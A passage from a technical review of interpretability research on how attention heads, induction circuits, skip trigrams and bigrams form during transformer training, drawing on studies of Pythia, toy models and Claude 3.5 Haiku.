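Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model by measuring how each head affects each prediction. They used a quantity called susceptibility. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a text $x$, it is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\,\text{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the change in the model's average loss when only that head's weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one prediction, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance is over small random changes to the weights, which favour changes that do little damage. Suppose the changes to a head that hurt the model overall also tend to make $y$ less likely. The susceptibility is then negative, and the researchers infer that the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head opposes it.

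With 16 heads, each prediction has 16 susceptibilities. At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.81% of the variation between predictions. This direction roughly measured whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed a token. By the end, it accounted for 95.19%, so the unexplained variation had grown from 1.2% to 4.8% of the total.

Some of the new variation came from the induction heads. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second most important direction's share of the variation among induction patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Smaller changes had begun at around step 2,000, about when the links between the first-layer and second-layer parts of the induction circuit started to strengthen, but most of the improvement in using the prompt came after step 8,500. In the toy models, too, the parts of a circuit grow for some time before predictions improve much.

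Wang and colleagues also plotted the 16 numbers for each prediction as a point in two dimensions, using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. One group of points, made up of spaces and line breaks, formed a fin that stuck out from the rest. They were arranged roughly by how many other spaces and line breaks came directly before them. The model seems to count these characters, though the researchers have not worked out how.

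Three more models, trained from different random weights and with the data in a different order, developed much the same map, although the heads that did a given job differed between runs. The maps can distort long distances, and the prominence of spaces probably depends on how the tokenizer splits text. The study's eight token types included induction patterns, word endings and numbers but not skip trigrams, so it cannot show when individual skip trigrams formed.

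### What do feed-forward layers take over?

In a full transformer, feed-forward layers can store bigrams, leaving attention heads freer to use the prompt. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested this in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* with a modified recall task. Each text contained a trigger token, followed half the time by an answer specific to that text and half the time by a generic token shared by all texts. The generic token represents a word like "the" after "in", which is likely in almost any text.

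The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers. It learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and formed an induction head later. After training, it gave the generic token a probability of about one half, as it should. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the specific answer a probability of about 0.98. The bigram was therefore stored mostly in that layer, and the attention head did not attend to the generic token even when that token followed an earlier trigger.

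A simplified one-layer version helps explain the division. After one step of training from zero, the feed-forward layer favours the generic token by an amount proportional to its frequency $\alpha$. With the same learning rate, the attention layer contributes only about $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens. The attention layer also needs roughly $N$ examples for this signal to stand out from the noise, while the number the feed-forward layer needs hardly depends on $N$.

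Without feed-forward layers, the value matrix stored both kinds of information. The generic token occupied a single direction with a small singular value, and deleting that direction mostly removed the token. However, Chen and colleagues had frozen the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the model could not learn bigrams through the direct path. Im and colleagues' model learned them in its trained output matrix. An attention-only model can therefore store bigrams outside its heads, but it has fewer places to do so than a model with feed-forward layers.

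Feed-forward layers can also affect whether an induction head forms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* trains two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them and never developed an induction head. Its attention layers collected information about which chain had produced the prompt, and its feed-forward layers encoded pairs of tokens and retrieved the right probabilities.

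That circuit needs nonlinear processing, because an average of linear representations of neighbouring tokens gives only how often each token occurs. An attention-only model could not identify the chain from pairs in this way, so it would not show the competition between the two circuits. The researchers showed that the number 94 depended on this competition. Slowing the induction circuit's training roughly doubled the number, and helping the model memorise raised it about tenfold.

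With more chains, the model developed the induction head that runs mainly through the first feed-forward layer. The researchers found this route by replacing the signal on each connection with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Someone who multiplied only the attention matrices together could conclude that the two heads were barely connected.

Despite this difference, an attention-only model with eight parameters, plus learned scores for distance, predicted when the induction head would form. With a loss only on the last token, the formation time should grow as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, so going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should multiply it by 3.2. Standard transformers without the first feed-forward layer followed this rule. The corresponding formula for a loss at every position also worked for a more standard architecture with ordinary stochastic gradient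 descent and relative position scores. The theory did not capture the effects of more elaborate optimizers and position encodings.

### From tables of tokens to tables of features

In large models, attention depends on much more than the identity of two tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the QK table to features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features. If feature $m$ has strength $a_m$ at the destination and direction $f_m$, and feature $n$ has strength $b_n$ at the source and direction $g_n$, the attention score is

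$$\text{score}=\sum_{m,n}a_m b_n\,\big(f_m^T W_{QK}\,g_n\big)+\text{remaining terms}$$

The remaining terms involve constants and activity the features don't capture. If every feature were a single token, this would be the expanded QK table of Elhage and colleagues.

The researchers applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One text mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", and the model correctly predicted "Sally" next. The important heads attended to names in general, and more specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", only in these heads' attention scores, the model predicted typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

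This is an induction head in a broad sense, but it has more parts than the toy version. With "Aunt Mary Sue", matches on "Mary" and on the idea of an aunt or uncle contributed separately to the score, so the QK matrix used at least two independent directions. The heads that passed information from "Aunt" to "Sally" also relied on features for titles and first names. The researchers left the role of position for later work, so they could not say how much these heads resembled the purely positional ones in toy models.

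Other heads computed something close to a skip trigram between features. On yes-or-no questions about a banana's color, one group of heads attended from "yellow" back to "banana" and output a signal that the property was plausible. Another group attended from "red" back to "banana" and output a signal that the statement did not fit. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Here A and B are features of tokens, and C is a feature that later layers use rather than the next word.

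The method explains scores rather than attention weights. Explaining why a head attended to one word also requires explaining why competing words had lower scores, and the researchers still had to look for such effects by hand. Shlegeris found the same gap in the skip-trigram description.

### A penalty that separates skip trigrams

Jermyn and colleagues tried to replace a real attention layer with a much wider one, in which each head would do one recognisable job. They trained the new layer to imitate the old one under a penalty that, for each head, was

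$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^\beta,\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the nuclear norm.

A small calculation shows why $\beta$ has to lie in that range. Suppose one head contains two unrelated skip trigrams, each with strength 1 in both matrices. Both norms are 2, so the penalty is $4^\beta$, or 2.8 for $\beta=0.75$. Putting the skip trigrams in separate heads lowers the total penalty to $1+1=2$. An induction head that matches tokens using two directions and copies information in two others also has a penalty of 2.8. But dividing it into rank-one heads takes four heads, one for each pair of matching and copying directions, which raises the total penalty to 4.

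The trained layer contained heads for specific skip trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy, which the researchers blamed on difficulties with training. Even clean results would have been weak evidence that the original model stored skip trigrams separately, for the same reason as with *Gated Attention Blocks*.

Two of their other experiments suggest that attention in real models is harder to divide up. In an 18-layer model, they decomposed the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. Decomposing both layers together took about half as many active features as decomposing them separately, for the same error, so some attention features seem to span layers. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one QK features, which are the closest equivalent of single entries in a QK table. The reconstruction was poor, and about a thousand induction features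 accounted for nearly all of it. The researchers suspected that rank-one features were too simple, though they could not rule out a training problem.

### Checkpoints of larger models

Saved checkpoints let researchers look for the same stages in models not designed for this kind of research. Chen and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-1B, another model in the Pythia family, on 100 sentences whose next word should be the name of an indirect object. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model's top prediction was "the", a common word after "to". The correct name began to rise in the model's predictions after step 500, and after step 2,000 the model ranked it above both "the" and the repeated name.

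At step 14,000, the researchers simplified some feed-forward matrices by keeping only their largest singular values. This raised the probability of the correct name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 50% to 3% and that of "Spain" rose from 8% to 30%. The large model therefore also learned a bigram before a circuit that uses the context, and kept much of the bigram in its feed-forward layers. But the name task requires several kinds of attention head, so the model would probably have learned it later than the bigram under almost any theory.

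*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks circuits through the training of three architectures with around a billion parameters each. It uses 2,000 sequences, each of which contains a random pair of tokens among filler and ends by repeating the first token of the pair. The correct prediction is the second token. Because the pairs are random, memorised skip trigrams don't help the model make this prediction.

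The study classifies heads by how much more they attend to a target position than to the others. When attention sinks are common, at least 70% of heads are classified as attending mainly to the first token. Sorting heads only by their strongest attention pattern could miss some that also perform induction. The study therefore selects every head whose induction score passes a threshold, then switches off the whole group to see whether the model's ability to perform induction disappears. Its six categories of head do not include skip trigrams, so it is better suited to finding when induction heads form than to testing the skip-trigram equations.

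### Which predictions have researchers tested directly?

A direct test of a theory checks whether a trained model matches the number, weights or intervention effect that the theory predicted. Learning stages that look like the predicted ones are weaker evidence, because many theories of learning predict that simple and common patterns tend to be learned first.

| Result from small models | Evidence from more realistic models | Type of evidence |
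|---|---|---|
| Early weights follow from word statistics | Close match on TinyStories (Im and colleagues) | Direct, though mainly for the content of the weights and not their growth rates |
| Faster QK learning sharpens attention | The earlier SQuAD experiment | Direct |
| Induction heads take longer to form in longer sequences | The $N/\log N$ rule in standard transformers | Direct, but on Markov chains |
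| Bigrams come before skip trigrams, and induction heads come later | Stages of the Pile model | Resemblance |
| Heads start alike and then specialise | Learning coefficients in the Pile model | Resemblance |
| A skip trigram that is a tenth as frequent takes ten times as long | None of these studies measured it | Untested |

Researchers could test the last prediction with a one-layer version of the Pile model. They would choose skip trigrams of similar strength but different frequency, and track each one's QK and OV entries across many checkpoints. The tenfold ratio assumes plain gradient descent, so they would have to train the model that way. They would also need to delete what the heads copy from the source token at each checkpoint, in case the model had learned a phrase through competition.
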